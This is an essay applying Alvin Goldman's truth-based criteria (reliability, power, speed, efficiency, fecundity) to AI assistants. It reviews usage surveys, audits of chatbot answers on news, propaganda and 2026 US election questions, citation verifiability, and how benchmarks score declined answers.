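# Judging AI assistants by whether they spread true beliefs

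## What it means to grade an information source by truth

Social epistemology is the study of how people come to know things through one another. For centuries, epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, concentrated on the lone thinker reasoning from the contents of his own mind. But most of what people believe about medicine, history or yesterday's election came from other people. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman (1938–2024) built a research program on that fact. He proposed grading the practices and institutions that spread information by one result, whether the people who rely on them end up with true beliefs. Philosophers have applied this test to courts, newspapers and the early internet. It applies as readily to AI assistants, meaning conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, along with their search tools, their companies' rules and their interfaces.

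### Truth, error and ignorance

In an early statement of the program, *Foundations of social epistemics*, Goldman (1987) argued for appraising social procedures by their tendency to foster true belief. He rejected relativism, consensualism (roughly, counting agreement as success) and expertism (deferring to whatever the experts think). Consensus is a poor standard because people can agree on something false. As Goldman (1999) remarked in *Social Epistemology*, it would be no great intellectual achievement if everybody agreed that the earth was flat.

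Philosophers call the resulting position veritism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* defines it as the view that, in matters of knowledge, only true belief is good in itself and only false belief is bad in itself. Goldman (2009), in *Social Epistemology: Theory and Applications*, ranks being informed about a question as best, being uninformed as worse, and being misinformed as worst. The ranking also extends to credence, which is how strongly a person believes something, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A rise in credence from 0.4 to 0.8 is a gain if the claim is true and a loss if it is false. Goldman calls what is gained or lost veritistic value, and he proposed a measure of it.

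Error ranks below ignorance, so a rule that keeps people from hearing things can help them or hurt them. Goldman's example is British libel law, which required a newspaper to prove its allegations if it was sued. The law was presumably meant to keep false and defamatory stories out of print, but it kept out true ones as well. The European edition of the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Saudi Arabia was monitoring the bank accounts of prominent Saudi businesses for money going to terrorist groups. No newspaper could prove such secret surveillance in open court. In 2006 Britain's highest court sided with the paper, and Goldman judged that this change in the law would arguably help readers learn the truth on balance. An AI company faces much the same tradeoff when it decides how often its assistant should decline to answer.

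Philosophers have cared as much about good reasons as about truth, since a person can be right by luck and a careful reasoner can end up wrong. Goldman did not deny that justification matters, but he put truth first because he found justification and rationality "trickier topics than truth". For example, Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine disagreed about whether the earth circles the sun. Galileo counted what he saw through a telescope as evidence about the heavens, while Bellarmine counted Scripture. Each could call himself justified by his own rules, and deciding whose rules were better requires a theory of justification, which philosophers still dispute. Goldman thought the relativist's case against objective rules was weak, but his program does not require settling that dispute, because the claim that the earth circles the sun is true or false regardless of what either man believed. He did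 allow that ignorance is sometimes preferable, as when strangers don't know what is in one's medical records.

Grading a source by truth seems to require already knowing the truths, which would make the source unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* offers one reply, which is that better evidence sometimes turns up later. Medieval courts gave up trial by ordeal partly because other people confessed, or new eyewitnesses came forward, after an ordeal had indicated that someone was guilty.

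In other cases mathematics can settle the matter in advance. Goldman and Moshe Shaked proved a theorem about people who use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a patient tests positive for a disease. If the doctor has accurate estimates of how often the test is positive in people with the disease and in people without it, then using the test can be expected to move her credence toward the truth. The theorem also requires that her starting credence be neither 0 nor 1 and that the two rates differ. Goldman extended the point to testimony, since a report is also evidence. A listener can expect to gain from a report if he knows how likely the source would be to make the claim if it were true and if it were false. Goldman conceded that these likelihoods are hard to determine. Researchers studying AI assistants usually use a simpler method. They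 ask questions whose answers they already know and count how many the assistant gets right.

### Five criteria, and the printing press

Whether a source leads people to the truth is a broad question, and Goldman proposed five narrower standards in books published in 1986 and 1992. In *Internet Epistemology*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (1997) applied each standard to the printing press and then used them to assess the Web, which was new at the time.

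- Reliability is the share of true beliefs among all the beliefs a source produces. Scribes added mistakes as they copied, and hand-drawn maps were often badly distorted. A press turned out many copies without introducing new errors, and printers could send out errata to correct the old ones.
- Power is a source's ability to give people true answers to the questions that interest them. With more books within reach, scholars could check one against another, and the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe used print to detect anomalies in old records.
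- Speed is how quickly a source leads to true answers. Scholars no longer had to travel to a distant library to consult a rare copy, and printed tables of logarithms spared astronomers a great deal of arithmetic.
- Efficiency is how well a source limits the cost of getting true answers. Copying by hand consumed huge amounts of labor, and printing put books into circulation for a fraction of that.
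- Fecundity is how many people gain true beliefs from a source. By Thagard's figures, the number of books available went from 30,000 before Gutenberg to 9 million by 1500.

Reliability and power are easy to confuse. Suppose someone has 100 questions and believes every answer he gets. A cautious librarian answers only 20 of them, all correctly, so her reliability is 100% and her power is 20%. A talkative neighbor answers all 100 and gets 80 right, so he scores 80% on both. Anyone choosing between them has to weigh the neighbor's 20 errors against the 80 questions the librarian leaves unanswered, and the criteria alone do not determine how much an error should count.

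The other three criteria are also inadequate on their own, because they reward cheap, fast copying for a mass readership, which spreads nonsense just as well as knowledge. Such copying counts in a source's favor only to the extent that the contents are true. Thagard called the press a mixed blessing, since printers looking for a profit were as glad to publish astrology as astronomy. Horoscopes were printed soon after Gutenberg's Bible, well before any astronomical observations.

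Thagard's verdict on the internet was largely favorable. The physicist Paul Ginsparg's archive of new physics papers, started in 1991, served more than 35,000 users in over 70 countries by 1996. Physicists whose libraries could not afford the journals could read new work as soon as anyone else. A standard reference book on genetic disorders cost $165 and came out in a new edition about every two years, while its online version changed almost daily. Search engines let scientists find answers in large databases that they would not have found otherwise. Thagard left reliability for last because it was the weak point. Anyone could post anything, and he cited a claim in an online discussion group that the U.S. Navy had shot down a passenger jet, TWA flight 800. But he also noted that web pages were easy to correct and that scientists could get quick criticism from colleagues by email.

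Thagard argued from examples and measured no error rates. He said he was describing the internet at its best, as used by working scientists who could tell good sources from bad. His method of comparison also applies to AI assistants. He compared the press with the scribe and email with paper mail, asking in each case what people would have used otherwise. That alternative is the baseline source, and a grade means little without one. For example, an assistant that is right 85% of the time is an improvement for someone who would have asked the talkative neighbor, but worse for someone who would have asked a good doctor. Don Fallis later examined Wikipedia in a similar way.

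### How far people rely on assistants

The importance of assessing AI assistants depends partly on how many people learn from them. They are not yet a primary source of information, at least for news, although they are now commonly described as one.

The Reuters Institute, a center for the study of journalism at Oxford, based its latest *Digital News Report* (2026) on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to the report's chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 10% of respondents use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call chatbots their main source of news. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. The trade publication Press Gazette noted from the same survey that use was not rising in the UK and the US.

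People who use chatbots for news tend to get plenty of news elsewhere. Among the heaviest news consumers, 18% use them for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Among these users, 42% ask follow-up questions, the most common use, and about a third ask for the latest news. Chatbots are faster than other ways of getting news for 39% of them, and 35% like the sense that they can get an answer to any question. Goldman would call these benefits speed and power, though the second may be only a feeling of power, since the answers may be false.

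Across the whole sample, 20% trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. The higher figure among users does not show that chatbots are accurate. Users may trust chatbots because the answers have served them well, or they may have started using chatbots because they already trusted them, and one cannot tell which from a single survey.

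OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from the end of September, refers to 1.2 billion weekly users, but that number includes people who come to write code, edit a letter or make a picture rather than to find something out. The best estimate of how much use is information-seeking comes from a working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, which OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presents as the largest study of actual consumer use so far. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports that information-seeking made up 24% of ChatGPT use in data that ran to June 2025, up from 14% a year earlier. People were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by that July, so a 24% share would be about 600 million requests for information daily.

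A wider category gives a higher figure. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collects usage figures from several companies, lists 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines asking as seeking information or clarification, and doing as getting the system to produce something. The 24% is too low because it leaves out practical guidance, a separate category in which people also gain new beliefs, such as how to treat a burn. The 49% is too high because some of those messages will be requests to reword an earlier answer. The right figure for ChatGPT seems to be somewhere between a quarter and a half. Other assistants are used differently. Computer and mathematical tasks alone accounted for 35% of conversations with Claude in February 2026.

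The 24% comes from data more than a year old, and use is changing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, describes a shift toward having ChatGPT complete tasks, especially at work. It still names information-seeking as one of the three leading uses, and asking remains the largest category outside work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that information retrieval was among the fastest-growing work tasks on individual accounts. So assistants are a minor source of news, mostly for people who have other sources, but a very large source of answers to other kinds of questions. Message counts cannot show whether assistants are anyone's *main* source for those other questions.

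### The assistant as an institution

Each assistant is built on a model, the trained network that produces its text. Goldman's test concerns what people come to believe, which depends on more than the model. Grading the model alone would be simpler, and is enough for some purposes, but not for this test.

*Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Goldman, 2000) lists a wide range of things to assess, including speakers and hearers, editors and publishers, communication technologies, and the legal and economic arrangements behind public speech. *Systems-oriented social epistemology* (Goldman, 2010) compares whole systems, such as traditional journalism and the blogosphere.

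Crime laboratories, which Goldman discussed in his 2009 paper, illustrate the reason. Each American jurisdiction typically relies on one laboratory, whose staff know that prosecutors like to hear that the evidence matches the defendant. The economist Roger Koppl argued that this monopoly leads to false matches. He and his colleagues ran a game that simulated the situation, and the systemic error rate fell by two-thirds when three senders reported to the receiver instead of one. Having more laboratories report changes their incentive to slant results without changing the science of fingerprints and DNA.

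Training shapes what an assistant says from memory. If the assistant has a search tool, its answer also depends on which pages the tool retrieves, and the rules of the company that runs it can override both. Google's search engine, for example, places AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its results, but the company switches them off for certain news queries, particularly about breaking events, and shows links to original reporting instead. If two people ask slightly different questions about the same war, one may therefore read an AI summary while the other reads a newspaper article, and no test of the underlying model would reveal the difference.

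An answer's effect also depends on what users do with it. In the Reuters Institute's survey, people who click through from a chatbot to a news source are more likely than search or social media users to say they want to verify the story or learn about its source. A false answer does less damage to a reader who checks it. Checking is easier when the interface displays sources prominently, and the interface is another part of the assistant that is separate from the model.

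Goldman arranged forms of communication on a line from private conversation, where people tell each other whatever they like, to the courtroom, where a judge controls what the jury may hear. AI assistants are hard to place on this line because talking to one feels like a private conversation, but one company sets the rules for hundreds of millions of these conversations. In that respect, an assistant is more like a newspaper or an encyclopedia than a knowledgeable friend, so it makes sense to judge it as an information institution, meaning a lasting arrangement through which many people form beliefs.

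AI evaluations often stop short of that. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), an unusually broad benchmark for its time, deliberately made no assumptions about the wider system around a model. It measured accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Accuracy bears directly on reliability. Efficiency there means the resources used to train and run a model, whereas Goldman's criterion concerns the resources a person uses to get a true answer. None of the measures corresponds to fecundity.

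There seems to be no published assessment of AI assistants on all five of Goldman's criteria, though one could easily go unnoticed in a literature this large. Anyone who wants such an assessment has to assemble it, taking the questions from Goldman and Thagard and the evidence from separate studies of accuracy, refusals, persuasion, cost and access. The fit will be imperfect because researchers did those studies for other purposes, on different models and in different years, and many of the studies score a system's answers without measuring what anyone believed afterward.

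## How often assistants' answers are true (reliability)

Goldman's reliability is T / (T + F), where T is the number of true beliefs a source produces and F is the number of false ones. An answer that nobody believes adds to neither number. No one seems to have measured this fraction for an AI assistant. Researchers who audit assistants usually measure the share of answers that a reviewer rates as accurate, which is easier to measure but can differ greatly from reliability.

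Suppose a voter asks how to register. An assistant tells her that registration closes on October 5, that she can register online and that she will need a photo ID. Only the last claim is false. She believes the claims about the deadline and the ID but skims past the one about registering online. She has formed two beliefs, one of them true, so the assistant's reliability in this exchange is 50%. An auditor who grades whole answers would give the assistant 0% because the answer contains an error, while an auditor who grades each claim would give it 67% because two of the three are true.

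Longer answers are more likely to contain an error, even if the share of claims that are false stays the same. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being true, an answer with ten claims has a 0.98^10, or about 82%, chance of containing no error. About 18% of such answers would therefore contain an error, even though only 2% of the claims were false. Most audits of assistants grade whole answers, and if a single error is enough to fail an answer, the error rate will be higher than the share of false statements that readers see. The error rate can also understate how often answers mislead, because an answer can mislead by what it leaves out even if every sentence in it is true.

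Any score also depends on which questions the researchers asked, what they counted as an error and what they compared the assistant with. Audits published in 2025 and 2026 differ on all three, so their error rates for the same few assistants range from 0% to 90%.

### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest audits so far. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audiences and included "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Journalists at each broadcaster rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, and checked whether the assistant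 had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. The broadcasters collected over 3,000 answers, including some to questions of their own, and the main results come from 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems in 31%, major accuracy problems in 20% and significant gaps in context in 14%. Some answers had more than one of these problems.

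The 45% counts answers with any significant issue, including true statements with useless links, so it overstates how often the assistants were wrong. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, because 72% of its answers had a serious sourcing problem. But all four assistants had accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of their answers. Someone who treated the overall figure as a measure of truth would conclude that Gemini was wrong about twice as often as Copilot, when their error rates were similar.

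The 20% figure is a more direct measure of reliability. It includes misquotations as well as factual errors, but leaves out errors that journalists considered minor. Among the 1,053 answers with a direct quote, 12% had a significant problem with it. Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. In late May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that he was still the pope, though Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death.

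The BBC had run a similar test by itself about six months earlier, so its own results give some idea of the trend. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, which looks like a real improvement. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but with 362 answers in the earlier round and 237 in the later one, that difference could be chance. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of three of the assistants between rounds, which may have hidden some progress.

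The results are hard to apply to ordinary use because each question began with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible," which few people would type. This made the study partly a test of how assistants handle the named broadcaster's material and may have caused some of the errors. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a Radio France comedy segment and presented the jokes as fact. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, since they fear losing readers to assistants and want more control over how AI companies use their work.

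A more serious gap, for Goldman's purposes, is that the study had no baseline. Nobody gave the 30 questions to people using a search engine or asked the journalists to rate newspaper articles by the same rules. A strict reviewer would surely find significant issues in some of those articles too. So the study shows that assistants made many mistakes about the news in mid-2025, but not whether people who switched to one from another source ended up better or worse informed. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also long out of date, and the EBU does not seem to have published a second round.

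### Questions built on propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with search engines on one narrow kind of question. NPR, the American public radio network, ran the experiment in July with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question (did this happen?) and a leading one that assumed the story was true (why did this happen?). They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access and to four search engines.

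In one of the stories, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot pointed out that it had not. On average, the chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. For full credit, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyze it accurately and reach the right conclusion.

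NPR used a looser standard to compare chatbots with search engines. A chatbot passed if it challenged the falsehood in any way. A search engine passed if at least one relevant link on its first page did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, even if most readers would have clicked on another. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines. Since the standard was generous to search, this is fairly good evidence that a person who wonders about a story of this kind is better off asking a chatbot than looking through links.

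On average, AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the links beneath them, but the search engines differed widely. Google's summaries usually corrected the false story, Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for under half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers. The summaries also make search harder to use as a baseline, because Google users cannot turn them off and many people who "just search" now read an AI-written answer first.

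Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. That is a fair objection to reading the results as a general failure rate. The experiment used fifteen false stories chosen because hostile governments were pushing them, so it provides little evidence about how assistants handle questions about tax or gardening. But it covers the situation in which a false answer is most likely. The political scientist Morgan Wack told NPR that, in his research, AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

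NewsGuard's other audits show how much the results depend on how refusals are counted. *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (beSpacific, 2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of NewsGuard's tests in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If every remaining answer was correct, they answered 51% of the questions correctly in 2024 and 65% in 2025. Reliability covers only the questions that got an answer. By that measure the chatbots still got worse, but false claims rose less steeply than they did across all tests, from 26% of answers (18 out of 69) to 35%.

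*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a newer NewsGuard audit that tested chatbots on false claims favoring China. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. But the audit counted refusals as failures, and the Chinese chatbots often refused to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal leaves the user ignorant but doesn't give her a false belief, so the 53% figure greatly overstates how often the Chinese chatbots spread falsehoods.

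### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

In the months before the US midterm elections of November 2026, news stories reported error rates as different as 14%, nearly a third, 48% and 90% for chatbots' answers about elections. Most of these figures come from fairly careful studies, and the differences shrink once one looks at what each study counted.

McQue (2026) publicized the 14% figure in an NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The figure comes from a report that a nonprofit commissioned from the firm Dewey Digital. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) summarize that report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven AI products, including Google's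 AI summaries.

The phrase "nearly a third" comes from *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026), an article in *Time*. It apparently refers to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization that studies disinformation. In June, the researchers tested six models on questions about ten states, in English and Spanish. They used official sources to write a full answer to each voting question before anyone graded the responses.

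The 90% figure comes from the company Forum AI and was reported in Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, including some about elections, and had experts judge the answers. The 48% figure comes from Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026), which describes a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides. It is the highest error rate the review found, so it can't be taken as the rate for chatbots in general.

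*AI and Elections* (2026), by the American nonprofit States United, reported less alarming results. It tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on routine questions about voter registration, polling places, dates and candidates, once in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026.

| Audit | Questions | What counted against an answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 | Routine voting questions, six states | A verifiable factual error | 6.9% (Google AI), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
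| States United, early 2026 | Routine voting questions, three states | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg, May 2026 | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| | | Any failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states, in English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| | | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
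| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, October 2026 | How to vote, from Google autocomplete | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| | | Could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline | 5.9% |

Much of the spread comes from different definitions of an error. Forum AI's 90% and 36% describe the same set of answers. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, failures included a clear partisan lean and a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Those may be real faults, but neither makes an answer false. The institute's 29% also includes the 16% of answers that were essentially right but left out something a voter might need. The institute found 12% of answers outdated or inaccurate, close to the nonprofit's 13.9%, although the two groups used different questions and worked four months apart. It seems reasonable to estimate that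 the main assistants, on average, give outdated or inaccurate answers to about one in eight English questions about how to vote in 2026.

The assistants included in that average differed widely. The nonprofit found that Claude was wrong or outdated in a third of its answers to voting questions, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. But the institute's ranking was similar. It rated 89% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. States United cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 44% of American adults said they use ChatGPT, far more than any other chatbot. An average that weights every assistant equally therefore probably overstates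 how often chatbot users met errors.

Every model also did worse in Spanish than in English. The institute rated 71% of English answers as accurate and complete, but only 55% of Spanish ones. The share that were outdated or inaccurate was 12% in English and 18% in Spanish.

The choice of states also pushed the institute's numbers up. Its researchers picked states with recent changes to election rules, pending lawsuits or a history of controversy, and they warn against treating the results as typical of the country. They asked each question only once, although a model can answer differently the next time. They also reached five of the six models through the interface for software developers, so voters using the ordinary apps may have seen different answers.

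States United's 0% requires the most caution to interpret. Partway through the second round, Google's AI began to answer many election questions with only a list of links. In one of the three test conditions, all 79 responses were lists of links. Such a list cannot contain a wrong deadline, so part of the improvement came from Google's AI giving no answer. That does not explain ChatGPT's fall from 8.2% to zero, which seems to be real progress on easy questions, though the second round covered fewer states.

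ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, though every name it gave was a real candidate. A reader who assumes such a list is complete will form a false belief, and an audit that checks one statement at a time will not detect the omission.

The longer trend is encouraging. In 2024, expert testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of AI models' answers to voting questions as inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the country. The more recent figure of about one in eight comes from different questions and raters, so the two are not directly comparable, but the drop is large enough to suggest that accuracy has improved.

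None of these audits tested what voters would have found without an assistant. An official election website would have given more accurate deadlines than any of the assistants. On other questions, voters may have done no better without one. In October 2026 the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted to inventing its survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found the fake polls in AI answers about 15 races. But the *New York Times* and other well-known poll aggregators had also included Wedgewood's numbers, so a careful voter who avoided chatbots could have read the same false figures there.

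### Choosing the questions

In the EBU's results, the share of answers with significant issues varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants had the most trouble with fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and detailed figures. The same journalists testing the same assistants could have reported a rate anywhere from about 10% to nearly 50%, depending on how hard the questions were.

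An assistant's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on individual questions, weighted by how often people ask each one. Auditors can estimate the error rate on a question by asking it many times and checking the answers. They mostly do not know how often people ask each question, and when they give all their questions equal weight, they are in effect guessing that people ask them equally often.

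Using Google's autocomplete suggestions is a reasonable attempt to do better, since they reflect what many people type, but people write to chatbots differently. They explain their circumstances, ask follow-up questions and return to a system that may remember earlier conversations. Most audits send one short question from a blank account. Researchers at MIT are studying how answers about elections differ from user to user. *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that the researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

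AI companies could solve the weighting problem by drawing a random sample from their own records, but the conversations are private, and someone would still have to find the right answer to each question. Checking a registration deadline takes a minute, but answering a question about a persistent cough may require a doctor to examine the patient. Auditors favor questions whose answers they can look up, and controversial subjects where mistakes would matter. The first preference may make assistants look more reliable than they are, since they can look up the answers too, while the second makes them look less reliable. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

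News and elections are also a small part of what people ask assistants about, so someone who mostly asks about cooking, homework or software can learn very little from these audits about how often the answers she gets are true.

Assistants also change faster than researchers can publish. Google, for example, changed its system in the middle of States United's study. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuous measurement instead of occasional audits. The case seems strong for reliability. If researchers asked the same questions every month and defined errors the same way each time, they could at least show whether assistants were improving, even if nobody agreed on the perfect set of questions.

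### Whether a reader can check the answer

Verifiability is how easily a reader can check an answer. It depends mainly on the sources the assistant cites, and a link helps only if it works and leads to a page that supports the claim.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a March 2025 test, still quoted, by the Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Some tools invented links or cited copies of the article on other sites, and the tools rarely reported that they could not find the article. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), ChatGPT was completely right on 28% of the excerpts and completely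 wrong on 57%, and Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37%.

The task was to trace a passage to its source, which is not what most people want from an assistant, so the results do not mean that 57% of ChatGPT's answers were false in the ordinary sense. They also do not show that search engines are better in general, because the researchers deliberately used excerpts that Google could find within its first three results. The Next Web wrote in May 2026 that the figures had not improved, but its evidence was about the accuracy of news answers, and it did not cite a repeat of the test.

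Missing links are probably a smaller problem now. In the BBC's first round, 25 answers had no direct link to a source, compared with only one in the second. It now matters more whether the linked pages support what the assistant wrote.

Two studies report very different rates of unsupported content, but they could easily reflect the same level of quality, because one counts claims and the other seems to count whole answers. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found that the cited sources did not support about 1 in 9 claims in Google's AI Overviews. States United cites a study commissioned by the *New York Times* in early 2026, which found that 37% to 56% of answers were unsupported, depending on the model. If each claim has a 1 in 9 chance of lacking support, independently of the others, an answer with four claims has a 38% chance of containing at least one unsupported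 claim, and an answer with seven has a 56% chance. The two studies used different samples, so this agreement may be partly luck.

An unsupported claim can still be true. In the Washington University study, only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest simply lacked a citation. These figures measure verifiability, so adding them to an error rate would be a mistake.

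The number of links is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between how a model cites sources and how accurate it is. GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited very different numbers and kinds of sources but were about equally accurate. A familiar source name is also an unreliable guide. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard found that chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian imitations of them. A reader who checked only the source's name might make the same mistake.

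Readers also need a source they can use. ChatGPT gave about ten links per answer in States United's second round, but it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers. When asked for the nearest polling place, it mentioned the site 88.2% of the time, because it could not look up the voter's address itself. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that when assistants cited official sources in Spanish answers, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish.

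Google's change of format shows that verifiability can conflict with other goals. Its summaries answering election questions cited 3.7 sources on average, and the lists that replaced them had 9.6. The lists gave voters plenty of pages to consult and no AI-written claims to doubt, but voters had to find the answers themselves.

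## How many questions get a true answer (power)

Unlike reliability, power accounts for the questions a source leaves unanswered. If a person has Q questions and the source gives her true beliefs about T of them, its power is T / Q. An answer in the source counts only if she finds it. Thagard thought the size of the early Web could limit its power, since people got lost following links.

Suppose a user asks two assistants the same 100 questions and believes whatever they tell her. Assistant A answers all 100 and gets 90 right, so its reliability and its power are both 0.90. Assistant B answers 60, gets 59 right and declines the other 40, so its reliability is 59/60, or 0.98, and its power is 59/100, or 0.59.

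If she switches from B to A, she gains 31 true beliefs and 9 false ones. Whether she should switch depends on how much worse a false belief is than no belief. If a true answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a false answer loses p points, A scores 90 − 10p and B scores 59 − p. Their scores are equal when p is 31/9, or about 3.4.

| Points lost for each false answer | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
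| 0 | 90 | 59 |
| 1 | 80 | 58 |
| 3 | 60 | 56 |
| 9 | 0 | 50 |

Someone settling arguments about old films loses little by being wrong and should prefer A. A parent checking the dose of a child's medicine should prefer B, because a wrong dose can hurt the child, while a parent who is told "I don't know" will ask a pharmacist.

A user may still get answers elsewhere to the questions B declines. If she took the 40 questions B declined to other people, and they answered 35 correctly and none wrongly, she would end up with 94 true beliefs and one false one, which is more true beliefs and fewer false ones than A gives her. But many people wouldn't bother to ask anyone else.

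### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

Anyone who designs a test of factual knowledge chooses a value for p, even if only by leaving it at zero. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have a single undisputed answer, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. They marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The share of all questions that a model got right corresponds to power, and the share of attempted questions it got right corresponds to reliability.

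Two of the models Wei and colleagues tested resemble A and B, though both did far worse. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined only 1% of the questions and got 38% right. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% and got 29% right, but it was right on 44.5% of the questions it answered, against 38% for GPT-4o. Wei and colleagues' F-score, which combines the share right among all questions with the share right among those answered, put GPT-4o slightly ahead, at 38 to 35. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right reverses the order, with Claude at −7 and GPT-4o at −23.

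The F-score also has a loophole. A model that scores below 50% can raise its score by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. Wei and colleagues noted that an explicit penalty for errors avoids this, although someone has to choose its size. With a penalty of 9, a model scores above zero only if it gets more than 90% of its attempted questions right, and none of the models they tested came close.

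SimpleQA's scores are now mostly of historical interest. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, reported wrong reference answers, lopsided topics and redundant questions in SimpleQA and replaced it with a cleaner set of 1,000 questions. The best F-score on that set at the time was 55.6.

Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, published a newer test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models are told to answer only if they are confident. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so p is 1. A model that declined every question would score zero, and only three of the 36 models tested in 2025 scored higher. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, got 4.8.

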